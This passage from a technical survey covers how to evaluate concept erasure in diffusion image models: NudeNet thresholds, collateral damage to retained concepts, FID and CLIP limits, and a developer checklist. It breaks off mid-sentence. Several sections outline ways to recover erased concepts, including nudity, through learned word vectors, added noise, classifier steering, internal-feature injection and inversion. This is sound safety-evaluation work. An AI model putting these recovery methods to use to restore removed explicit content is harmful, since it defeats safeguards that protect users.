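The first test of an edited model is ordinary use, where removal works best. When a prompt names the removed object, most edits keep it out of the picture nearly every time. Bui and colleagues removed five object classes at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, asked for each class by name and ran a classifier on the pictures. After UCE, the classifier's top prediction was never the removed class. After ESD, the weakest of the five earlier methods in their comparison, it was the removed class in 4.5% of pictures, down from 78% before the edit.

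Nudity requires a different test because models also generate it from prompts that don't ask for it. Researchers usually generate one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and run a detector called NudeNet on the results. NudeNet marks body parts, labels each one as covered or exposed, and gives each label a confidence score. Gandikota and colleagues counted nine of its classes for exposed body parts, and many later papers do the same. The exposure rate is the share of images with at least one counted part above a chosen confidence threshold.

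With the detector's threshold at 0.5, Bui and colleagues measured exposure rates of 2.36% for ESD, 3.42% for UCE and 9.27% for Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method from 2023. Interpreting these figures requires the rate for the unedited model, which has to be estimated from two papers. Bui and colleagues found exposed female breasts in more than 320 of the unedited model's images, so its rate was at least 6.8%. *Selective Amnesia* (2023), which introduced another removal method, gives counts that add up to 809 exposed parts for the same model and prompts. The rate was therefore at most 17%, which assumes that every part was in a different image. This range is approximate because the two papers may have set the detector differently. It implies that ESD reduced the number of images with exposure by between 65% and 86%, and UCE by between 50% and 80%. Concept Ablation reduced it by less than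 half, and possibly not at all.

### What the detector counts

The threshold alone can change which method looks better. The table gives the exposure rates that Bui and colleagues measured on the same images at four thresholds. AGE is their own method.

| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 13.84% | 9.27% | 4.74% | 1.68% |
| UCE | 6.87% | 3.42% | 0.68% | 0.21% |
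| ESD | 5.32% | 2.36% | 0.74% | 0.23% |
| AGE | 5.06% | 1.53% | 0.32% | 0.04% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts UCE's rate by a factor of 33, even though the images are the same. ESD beats UCE by about 50 images at a threshold of 0.5, but the two are effectively tied at 0.8, where UCE leads by one image.

Papers use different thresholds for NudeNet. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX, in each case to match an earlier paper. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower values. Comparisons within one paper's table are usually sound, but a difference between rates from two papers may only reflect their different thresholds.

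The list of body parts counted as nudity matters at least as much. *Beyond Text Prompts* includes bare feet, armpits and bellies, as many papers do. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which tests removal on a newer autoregressive image generator, reports the count for each part. Before any edit, NudeNet found 1,042 exposed parts in the I2P images, of which 711 were armpits, bellies and feet. UCE lowered the total by more than a third, to 646, but almost all of the drop came from armpits, which fell from 485 to 104. Exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and exposed genitals rose from 3 to 22. By the standard most people would apply, the edit made this model slightly worse. ESD-u did better, reducing exposed female breasts to 76.

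NudeNet also makes clear mistakes. *Selective Amnesia* reports that, among the flagged images from its edited model, the detector often got a person's sex wrong, and that six images flagged for female genitals showed none. *VisualErase* describes a stricter check, in which an evaluator who doesn't know which model or attack produced an image looks for recognisable explicit anatomy. In one set of 118 cases, NudeNet flagged 36 and the stricter check flagged none. After a successful edit, false alarms like these may make up much of what NudeNet still flags.

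Errors can also make an edit look more successful than it is. If the edit damages the model so badly that it no longer draws people, NudeNet flags nothing, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* warns that the model then scores as safe for the wrong reason. The developer can guard against most of these problems with little effort by setting the threshold and the list of body parts before the edit, running the unedited model through the same test, reporting each part separately, and looking at a sample of both flagged and unflagged images.

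### Describing the concept without naming it

I2P shows what happens when a prompt doesn't mention nudity, but it can't show whether someone could get a removed cat or logo back by describing it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, covering 206 concepts: everyday objects, celebrities, art styles, brand logos and the seven categories of harmful content in I2P. Some prompts name the concept, while others use a synonym, a short description or a long one. For "dog", the long description mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a walk. A language model wrote the descriptions, and human raters checked that people understood them as intended. The researchers generated 30 images for each prompt and checked them with a classifier suited to the type of concept.

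The table turns their scores around to give the share of images in which the classifier still found the target.

| Model | Objects, named | Objects, long description | Harmful content, named | Harmful content, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3% | 76.8% | 52.9% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 18.6% | 34.5% |

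MACE almost eliminates objects when the prompt names them, but they still appear in three out of ten pictures when the prompt describes them instead. UCE is the worst of the three methods when the prompt names the object and the best when the prompt describes it at length, so a test that uses only names would rank the methods in the wrong order for anyone worried about descriptions. Described harmful content (last column) falls only modestly from the unedited model's rate, by about a quarter with ESD and about an eighth with the other two methods.

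The unedited model produced celebrities from long descriptions only 7.5% of the time, so the edited models' near-zero rate is a small drop.

*Fantastic Targets* and *EMMA* report very different results for Concept Ablation. *Fantastic Targets* found that after the method was applied, the classifier's first guess was something other than the removed class in 98.4% of images. *EMMA* used the method to remove everyday objects and still found the target in 83.5% of generated images. The two studies used different objects, classifiers and setups, and detector problems like those with I2P can't explain so large a gap in pictures of bicycles and cats. A method's published score is therefore weak evidence about a particular edited model, and developers have to test the copy they will release.

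### Reaching the concept by another route

In a recovery test, researchers go beyond ordinary prompts, such as descriptions, and look for any input or internal change that brings the concept back. Minh Pham and colleagues gave the first broad warning in 2023, when they showed that specially constructed inputs could bring back supposedly erased concepts in models edited with a range of methods.

The distinction that Lu and colleagues draw between avoidance and destruction tells a tester what to look for. Bayes' rule splits a model's chance of drawing picture $x$ for prompt $c$ into two factors:

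$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how readily the model produces the picture without any prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ links the picture to the words. Avoidance interferes with $P(c \mid x)$, while destruction lowers $P(x)$. If an edit has only broken the link to the words, someone should still be able to generate the picture by a method that doesn't rely on them.

Lu and colleagues tested concept removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a garbage truck, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They removed each concept with seven methods and generated more than 100,000 images. Five of the methods are familiar (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE and STEREO), and the other two, gradient ascent and Task Vector, are blunter. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the target concept, so the model gets worse at drawing it. Task Vector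 trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

They began with two existing attacks on the text input. One learns an artificial word vector from example pictures of the target, and the other searches for a string of real tokens. They then added four kinds of test of their own:

- **Visual context.** The edited model fills in the masked centre of a picture of the target, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
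- **Extra noise.** The tester keeps the original prompt but adds more randomness at each step, so that generation wanders into regions it would normally miss.
- **Steering by a classifier.** A small classifier estimates at each step whether the unfinished picture contains the target, and the program nudges the picture toward a "yes".
- **Tracing.** The researchers strengthen the edit gradually and watch what the concept's name produces along the way.

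The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target under each test. The last row instead gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better. The UCE-edited models showed the target in 4.4% of images under ordinary prompts and in 71.2% with the learned word vectors. For STEREO, the share rose from 0.0% to 6.3%.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
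|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned word vector | 71.2% | 65.9% | 58.2% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Searched prompt | 26.8% | 21.0% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Filling in a masked picture | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 66.8% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Finishing the original's picture | 42.7% | 37.8% | 36.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Classifier steering | 45.6% | 47.8% | 33.3% | 30.2% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
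| Classifier steering with extra noise | 75.6% | 73.3% | 36.7% | 35.1% | 20.3% | 4.1% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 60.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

ESD-u falls between the two groups, at 31.8% with a learned word vector and 16.6% with a searched prompt.

A single test can mislead. RECE looks nearly as robust as STEREO when tested only with the searched prompt, but it produces the target in more than half of the images with a learned word vector, and in more than a third when it finishes an image the original model began. Task Vector withstands the learned word vector but not classifier steering. STEREO also has a worse result than its 6.3%, since steering and noise together bring the target back in a fifth of images. The most effective test can also differ for individual concepts. Lu and colleagues used the noise test to recover "church" from models where both text attacks had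 failed.

The noise result calls for some caution because Lu and colleagues tried six noise levels, which gave the model several chances to produce the concept. If a success at any level counts, six independent tries at UCE's ordinary rate of 4.4% would yield at least one success about 24% of the time, slightly more than the 21.9% in the table. Anyone reporting a recovery test should say how many attempts it allowed and give the unedited prompt the same number.

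Tracing separates the two mechanisms more clearly than the percentages do. As the edit gets stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector steadily degrade the concept and push it toward a nearby one. ESD-x and ESD-u switch more abruptly to varied pictures, much like those the model produces with no prompt. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid the concept rather than destroy it. They add that the division isn't absolute, since STEREO, MACE and Task Vector look like avoidance in some tests and destruction in others.

 

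Models edited with STEREO or gradient ascent best resist recovery of the erased concept, but they generate unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Part of their apparent robustness may therefore come from general damage to the model.

### Putting the missing signals back

A tester with full access to the weights can also change what happens inside the network. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such procedure, SAE-Audit. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

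The audit begins with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. Comparing the two shows which features respond to the cat. The researchers then run the same prompts through the edited model and find features that now respond less to the cat. They take 30 of these, measure how strongly each responded in the original model, and add that pattern to the edited model's signals during generation. They use the same pattern for every prompt and test it on scenes that were not used to choose it. As a control, they apply the same values to 30 other features chosen at random.

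Shi and colleagues tested each of six removal methods on 13 concepts. Recovery can be tested only where the edit worked under ordinary prompts, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough such cases. Nudity came back in 48% to 77% of cases, depending on the method, while the random control never exceeded 6%. Bicycles came back in 81% to 100% of cases. Monet's style never came back, and Van Gogh's came back in at most 15% of cases.

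These numbers probably overstate what the audit can do. The researchers call the results exploratory because they made some design choices after seeing test results. They also ran every audit twice, using a different rule each time to choose where in the network to intervene, and the headline table shows the better result for each combination. One rule recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations and the other in 37, while taking the better result for each combination gives 40.

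Recovery rates can be much lower when the procedure is fixed before new images are generated. For cats removed with UCE, the exploratory recovery rate was 76%. In a fresh test with a fixed procedure, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 new images (15%), against none of 48 for the random control. The difference is real but falls short of the 20-point margin the researchers had set for calling a concept recovered. In a separate sample, human raters accepted 10 of 20 images as a cat in the requested scene, against 1 of 20 controls. A pilot on FLUX found the target dog breed in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones. Neither fresh test covered nudity, so the 48% to 77% reported for it has not been checked in this way.

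The detector can also count fragments as a recovered concept. Some "recovered" cats were patches of fur with no animal, and in four of the bicycle results, repeated bicycle frames replaced the person the prompt had asked for.

### Whether the test supplied the concept

Recovery shows that the edited model can produce the concept under the test's conditions, but not necessarily that its weights had kept the concept, because the test may have supplied it. SAE-Audit uses a pattern from the original model, and Shi and colleagues found that this pattern can produce the target even when the prompt asks for something else. They accept that the edited model might be building the concept from the pattern.

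The problem is most severe for inversion, a test that starts from a picture of the target concept. The tester works backwards to the starting noise from which the edited model would generate that picture, then runs the model forward from this noise with an empty prompt. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that concepts reappeared more than 90% of the time when the tester had full access to the model. Rusanovsky (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found many starting points for each picture of an erased concept, inferred that the information persists in the model, and suggested that erasing it fully may be intractable.

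Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, ran a control that undermines the simple version of this inference. They applied inversion to an untrained network with random weights, and it too produced pictures that visibly resembled the target. Inversion fits the thousands of numbers in the starting noise to one picture, so the noise can encode much of that picture by itself.

Their remedy is to check whether the path from picture to noise looks like a real diffusion process. Training adds noise according to a known schedule, so the expected squared length of the latent at step $t$ is

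$$m_t = \bar{\alpha}_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1 - \bar{\alpha}_t) D$$

where $z_0$ is the clean latent, $D$ is how many numbers it contains, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as noise replaces the picture. Suppose $D$ is 16,000 and the clean latent has a squared length of 10,000. Halfway, with $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.5$, the expected value is 13,000, with a standard deviation of about 134. A path that passes through 12,900 is unremarkable, but one that passes through 5,000 is some 60 standard deviations too low. In the random network, the squared length collapsed in this way. In Stable Diffusion it stayed close to the expected course.

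TINA+ penalises paths that are much shorter than expected, and Xiang and colleagues still recovered concepts with it from models edited with twelve different methods. This is better evidence than inversion alone that visual knowledge survives the editing. Rusanovsky's finding that the starting points were about as probable as those of unrelated pictures is also evidence against a crude artefact. But a random network is an easy control to beat. A model trained on the same data minus the concept would be a harder one, because it would still have learned features such as fur, whiskers and four-legged bodies, and might well reconstruct a cat from a suitable start without having learned the concept of a cat.

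The tests of Lu and colleagues can also be judged by how much information about the target they give the model. Filling in a masked picture gives it most of the target, and the results vary only from 61.7% to 69.1% across six very different edits. The classifier may just be recognising the part of the picture that the mask left visible. Completing a picture that the original model started gives the edited model only a rough beginning, and the results range from 1.1% to 42.7%, so the edited model must be contributing something. The learned word vector also carries information from the example pictures, but it can't produce the target on its own, or it would have worked on the model edited by gradient ascent too. Extra noise carries no information about the target, so its successes are the strongest evidence that the concept remains, once the number of attempts is accounted for.

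Further training raises the same difficulty, because examples of the target concept can teach it to the model again. This happened after every type of edit in the toy networks of *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026).

Recovering a concept disproves a developer's claim to have deleted it only if the concept was still in the weights, but a claim of safety fails if users can recover the concept with little effort, wherever it came from. Inversion is a poor guide to that effort, because it starts from a picture of the target, which the user must already have. A single word vector that works with any prompt is more serious, because whoever has it can share it and others can use it to make new images.

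### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery can prove little about whether a concept is gone, as Monet's style shows. SAE-Audit's 30 features never restored it after any of the six edits. Shi and colleagues also tried a cruder intervention, which took the average difference between the original model's signals with and without the target and added it across all of them. This brought back Monet's brushwork, so the style had been recoverable all along, but not through those 30 features.

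A test with few attempts can also miss a remaining concept by chance. If a tester makes 48 attempts to generate the concept and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence, which is a lot for a model that will generate millions of images. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success, and the bound would still apply only to the kind of input tested.

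A failed attempt to recover the concept can be informative if the same test succeeds on another edited model. The learned word vector recovers the target in 71.2% of images from UCE but only 6.3% from STEREO, which shows that recovery by this route is much harder after STEREO. The tester should also check that the edited model still draws neighbouring concepts properly, to rule out general damage, and that the detector recognises the target in the unedited model's images. For Monet, it did so only 47% of the time.

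Which failures matter depends on how people can access the model. Users of a hosted service can usually change only the prompt, so testing the concept's name, descriptions of it and prompts found by search covers most of what they can try. Anyone who downloads open weights can also supply word vectors, add noise, steer generation or alter internal signals. Testing an open-weights model only with text prompts therefore misses most of the ways someone could try to recover the concept.

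## Checking what else the model lost

A developer wants an edit to remove the target concept without damaging the rest of what the model can do. Tests by Lu and colleagues suggested that a removed concept may be hard to recover partly because the model has become worse at generating images in general.

Control here means two measurable things: the forbidden concept stays out, and everything else the prompt asks for still appears as asked. When a prompt mentions the target, both have to hold in the same picture, so the quantity of interest is

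$$C = \Pr[\text{target absent, and every other requested thing present}]$$

Separate averages don't determine $C$. If 95% of pictures omit the target and 70% show everything else in the prompt (invented figures), $C$ could be anywhere from 65% to 70%. When a prompt doesn't mention the target, only the rest of the prompt counts, and the standard is the unedited model's result.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical way, called selective alignment, to score how well an image matches the rest of the prompt. A language model lists every physical thing in the prompt except the target, and a second model checks whether each one is in the image.

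By this definition, removing a concept usually gives the developer more control over that concept but less over everything else. The loss of control ranges from barely measurable to total, depending mostly on the method.

### Why neighbouring concepts change too

The toy layer in the discussion of closed-form edits moved a phrase that nobody had listed, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let $c$ be the target phrase's vector, with length one, and let $d$ be the change the developer wants in its output. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is $\Delta W = d\,c^{\top}$. Any other phrase $x$ of length one then shifts by

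$$\Delta W x = (c \cdot x)\, d$$

A phrase with a similarity of 0.8 to the target moves 80% as far as the target, and one with a similarity of 0.1 moves 10% as far. A list of retained phrases cancels the shift only for the phrases on it.

Two concepts can be similar in this sense without having similar meanings. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the text encoder gives overlapping representations to things that often appear together, such as nudity and people. Methods that train on pictures can similarly learn to suppress whatever the pictures share, including shape, pose and setting.

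### Neighbours and subclasses

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark of more than 100 concepts to measure this problem. For example, they removed "cat" and asked for a tiger, or removed one painter and asked for another with a similar style. They used at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt, and checked with a classifier whether the images showed what they had asked for. The table gives averages over 10 removed objects and 15 removed artists. AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder against adversarial prompts.

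| Model | Removed object still appears | Similar objects appear | Removed artist still appears | Similar artists appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

Removing an artist's style damages similar concepts more than removing an object does. After Receler removes one painter, the model can imitate similar painters only a third as often as before. UCE does the least damage, but the object it is supposed to remove still appears in two out of five pictures.

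Even UCE's high score for similar objects overstates how well it preserves them, because a classifier can recognise a tiger with a misshapen leg. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of retained concepts, with one picture in each pair from the original model and one from the UCE-edited model. The participants preferred the original model's pictures for overall quality and found them less distorted.

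The natural remedy is to add the neighbours to the list of things to preserve. When Amara and colleagues did this for "cat", adding tiger, panther and other relatives one at a time, pictures of the relatives improved, though not to their original quality, and the cat gradually came back. Adding unrelated entries such as "house" and "boat" did not improve pictures of the relatives. The cat may have come back because its vector is close to a mixture of its relatives' vectors. A matrix that leaves all the relatives alone would then have little room to change the cat.

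In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edit removes all of a concept and nothing else. They combined 79 everyday objects from 11 categories with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". After applying each of six removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, they generated four images per prompt.

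Removing a category had little effect on prompts for its members. After the removal of "vehicle", a classifier still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures when the prompt asked for a car, a bus or some variant, compared with 96% before the edit. In seven of the eleven categories, the figure stayed above 80% for every method. Removing a single object worked better, but the object still appeared in 23% to 34% of pictures across all its variants. A model could stop drawing a bird for the prompt "a bird" but still draw one for "a red bird". Removing an object's variants one after another was a partial remedy, and it suppressed the object better than removing them all at once.

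The same edits also damaged concepts the model was meant to keep. Accuracy on retained objects fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and the losses were largest for concepts similar to the target. After any of the methods removed "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the previous table. UCE lowers scores by about two points on similar objects in one study and by about 25 points on retained objects in general in the other. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since 63 of every 64 in the second study attach at least one attribute to the object. I would not treat either number as the general loss from UCE; a developer has to measure it on the prompts that users will write.

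Even when a removal works, the model can also put attributes on the wrong object, which is a failure of control. Saha and colleagues prompted for the target object with an attribute, alongside an object the model was meant to retain, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The unedited model gave the attribute to the second object 35% of the time. After removal this rose to between 52% and 61%, and some of the birds were wooden although the prompt asked only for a wooden bench. The model's attention maps show the word "wooden" shifting from the place where the bench would have been to the bird.

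### Colours, positions and numbers

Removing a concept can also damage a model's output on unrelated prompts. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 variants of published methods, then gave the models harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used two public benchmarks of composition, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, which check whether the objects in an image match the prompt in colour, position and number.

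They also took the 200 I2P prompts most relevant to nudity, had a language model rewrite each one to remove the nudity, and scored how well the pictures matched the rewritten prompts. In the table, SPM is the small adapter of Lyu and colleagues, and SalUn uses unsafe images to find the parameters to change. The changes in the table are relative to the unedited model.

| Model | Nudity removed | Composition, mean change | Two requested objects both appear | Rewritten prompts, change | FID |
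|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | – | 35.1% | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | 32.3% | −2.9% | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | 26.8% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 34.3% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | 24.0% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | 24.2% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | 19.9% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | 3.5% | −74.4% | 22.97 |

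Compared with the unedited model, the model edited with AdvUnlearn was slightly better at generating a single requested object, succeeding 93.1% of the time. But it succeeded only a little over half as often when the prompt asked for two objects. A developer who tested it only with prompts like "a photo of a dog" would miss this loss.

Averaged over the 17 variants, the largest relative loss on T2I-CompBench++ was in object position, at 41%. I'd put less weight on this than the paper does, because the unedited model scored only 0.117 out of 1 in that category. On GenEval, it placed objects correctly in just 3.3% of pictures, so the reported 38.5% drop is a fall to 2.0%. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), which did not involve concept removal, ranks spatial relations as harder for diffusion models to recombine than counts or attributes. The losses in colour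 (29%) and counting (23%) are better evidence of damage because they start from higher scores.

The paper describes a consistent trade-off between removal and composition, but ACE is an exception. It removed almost all the nudity and left composition unchanged, but it did worse on the rewritten prompts, which are the harmless prompts closest to the target. UCE showed roughly the opposite pattern, with little loss on those prompts but a clear loss on prompts for two objects. Composition tests and neighbour tests therefore measure different things, and a model that passes one should still be given the other.

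### Harmless things that vanish with the target

For the developer removing nudity, the most important ability to preserve is generating people. Kim and colleagues tested this by prompting edited models for a person. CLIP, a model that scores how well text and images match, then chose the best label for each picture from "person" and 80 unrelated object names. It chose "person" for 97% of the unedited model's pictures. After nudity removal, the figure was 89% for ESD, 83% for UCE, 36% for AdvUnlearn and 11% for STEREO.

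Removing other targets also caused unintended losses. Removing Van Gogh with MACE cut the score for "stars" from 89% to 5%, presumably because of *The Starry Night*. Removing the tench, a freshwater fish, with STEREO cut "freshwater" from 95% to 62%.

The exact percentages are unreliable. Human counts of the same concepts agreed well with the scores overall (a correlation of 0.905), although the people STEREO drew were often present and just hard to recognise. However, when the researchers replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, AdvUnlearn went from second worst to best, at 80%, well above the unedited model's 47%. The paper still describes the ranking as stable. UCE's score also differs between two of the paper's tables, 83% in one and 91% in the other. STEREO scores well below the unedited model with either scorer, so its loss is clear despite these problems, but differences of a few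 points between methods are too small to act on.

Removing a concept can also change how a model shows people's bodies while keeping the people in the picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods on this in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts before and after each edit, then subtracted the percentage reduction in ordinary parts (feet, armpits and bellies) from the percentage reduction in breasts, genitals and buttocks. A positive number means that exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks fell by a larger percentage than the ordinary parts.

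Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting did best, with 12.0 points, followed by ESD-x at 10.3 and AdvUnlearn at 10.1. UCE and MACE scored about 3.4. ESD-u scored −0.3, meaning it suppressed ordinary body parts such as the belly about as much as sensitive ones such as the breast. SalUn scored −6.4 because it suppressed ordinary parts more than sensitive ones. Chen and colleagues attribute SalUn's result to its training on unsafe pictures, which led the model to associate the whole body with nudity.

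The difference between the two removal rates doesn't show how high either rate is, though. An edit that removes 12% of the sexual content and nothing else would score better than one that removes 99% of the sexual content and 90% of the other content. An edit that puts clothes on a nude figure will also rightly cover the belly, so a drop in exposed bellies isn't always unwanted damage. A cleaner test would involve prompting the model for bodies that should show skin, such as a swimmer or an anatomy drawing, and checking that they come out intact. Edits may also change how a model depicts women and men, which is part of the question of bias.

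### Why FID and CLIP score miss these losses

Most papers on removal support the claim that the rest of the model is intact with two numbers, usually computed on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The first, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A pretrained network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

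$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, but the formula doesn't use the prompts. If a model swapped its images of dogs and bananas, so that people who asked for one got the other, its FID would not change.

The second number, CLIP score, does use the prompt. It is the similarity between CLIP's representation of the picture and its representation of the text, averaged over all the prompts, and the averaging is where a local loss disappears. Take an invented case with 10,000 captions, 100 of which ask for a tiger. Before the edit every picture scores 0.310. After it, the tigers are gone and those 100 pictures score 0.220, while the rest are unchanged. The new average is

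$$\frac{9{,}900 \times 0.310 + 100 \times 0.220}{10{,}000} = 0.3091$$

The model has lost every tiger, and the score has moved by less than 0.001.

Real results look much the same. In the table above, AdvUnlearn's FID is within 0.7 of the unedited model's, but it lost more than a third of its composition score. *Beyond Text Prompts* reports on models with "gun" removed. Two methods, Co-Erasing and the paper's own TICoE, had identical CLIP scores of 0.304, but requests for a camera succeeded 40% of the time after Co-Erasing and 92% after TICoE. UCE and Co-Erasing had nearly the same FID (35.6 and 35.9), but requests for a camera succeeded 87% of the time after UCE. Co-Erasing may have affected cameras because it learns from reference pictures as well as text, and cameras and guns are both dark objects that people hold up in front of them.

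FID isn't comparable across papers either. After MACE removed nudity, Kim and colleagues measured an FID of 12.7, which is better than the unedited model's 14.1 in the same paper. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 18.8, and Chen and colleagues, who targeted violence and horror at the same time, measured 51.2. Both scores are still useful for catching a collapse, such as EraseDiff's FID of 73 in *Erasure or Erosion?*, but a good value is weak evidence that the model still generates neighbouring concepts, people or pairs of objects well.

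### Whether newer methods do better

Much of this evidence concerns methods from 2023 and 2024. Papers on newer methods report much smaller losses, but there is a problem with how they show this.

For CeFlune, Li and colleagues report a removal score of 97% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the mean CLIP score falling only from 25.75 to 24.57 (on a scale 100 times larger than the one above). That rules out gross damage like SAeUron's, which lowered the score to 14.07 in the same comparison. But the score can miss narrower losses, since STEREO, the method that left a model barely able to draw a recognisable person, scored 24.74, slightly better than CeFlune. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tests the removal of cartoon characters, art styles and celebrities, and uses FID to assess the retained concepts, which for the cartoon characters are Pikachu, a dog and a legislator. Computing FID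 for one concept at a time makes it more sensitive to a local loss, but it still doesn't check whether a picture shows everything in its prompt.

Some papers use more demanding tests of their own. After removing "gun", TICoE kept cameras, phones and umbrellas at or near their original rate. After removing "tench", it kept goldfish at 96%, compared with 60% for UCE. ReCARE, proposed by Kim and colleagues, kept "person" at 94% while resisting attacks better than STEREO did. These are the right kinds of test, but in both cases the method's designers also designed the measure, and ReCARE trains directly on a list of co-occurring words. Lee and colleagues report gains for HiRM on UnlearnCanvas, an existing benchmark of objects and styles on which most earlier methods traded removal against retention. This is stronger evidence, though they ran the comparison themselves.

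Older methods have a mixed record when other researchers choose the test. AGE chooses its replacements to spare neighbouring concepts, but in Kim and colleagues' tests it scored 79% on "person", below plain ESD, and left the tench in 64% of pictures under ordinary prompts. These results may be unfair to AGE, because researchers with a rival method have little reason to tune it carefully. SPM preserved composition almost perfectly in one study but removed only 59% of the nudity there, and it had the lowest accuracy on retained objects in Saha and colleagues' study. ACE gives the most reason for optimism because its good result on composition comes from outside researchers, though its loss on rewritten prompts counts against it.

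Broader comparisons have found no overall winner. Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on 33 concepts, and Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods. In both studies, every method was weak somewhere. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) have since released *eval-unlearn*, a common testing library with a public leaderboard for nudity removal. It evaluates twelve methods on nine measures, and they report that it exposes trade-offs that uneven testing had hidden. The twelve include none of the 2026 methods discussed here. The better trade-offs reported for those newer methods are plausible, and developers have reason to try these methods, but so far almost all the evidence comes from their own authors.

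### What to measure before accepting the edit

The developer should run every test below on the unedited model too, with the same prompts and random seeds, and decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable.

1. For prompts that contain the target, count the pictures in which the target is absent and everything else is present. Moon and colleagues leave nudity out of this test because it colours the whole prompt, so for nudity use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person is clothed.
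2. Test the target's nearest neighbours. Moon and colleagues take the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP and generate ten images of each. Look at the worst words as well as the average, and generate more images of any that matter: with 100 images from each model, a fall from 90% to 80% is about the smallest that stands out from chance.
3. List what else appears in the original model's pictures of the target, and request each harmless item by itself. For nudity, start with "a person".
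4. Ask for two objects together, with different colours, and for specific numbers of things. Single-object prompts are too easy.
5. If the target is nudity, ask for swimmers, athletes and medical drawings, and check the anatomy.
6. Repeat any surprising result with a second classifier, and have people compare a sample of pictures from the two models without knowing which is which.
7. Compute FID and CLIP score to catch a general collapse, and reject the model if they are bad. Don't accept it because they are good.

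## Using removal to reduce demographic bias

An edited model can pass all of these checks and still draw nearly every chief executive as a man. When Gandikota and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a CEO, only 6% of the figures were women. The developer already has tools for removing concepts, so it is tempting to use them here too. But deleting "man" would leave no male CEOs at all, because removal and balancing have different goals:

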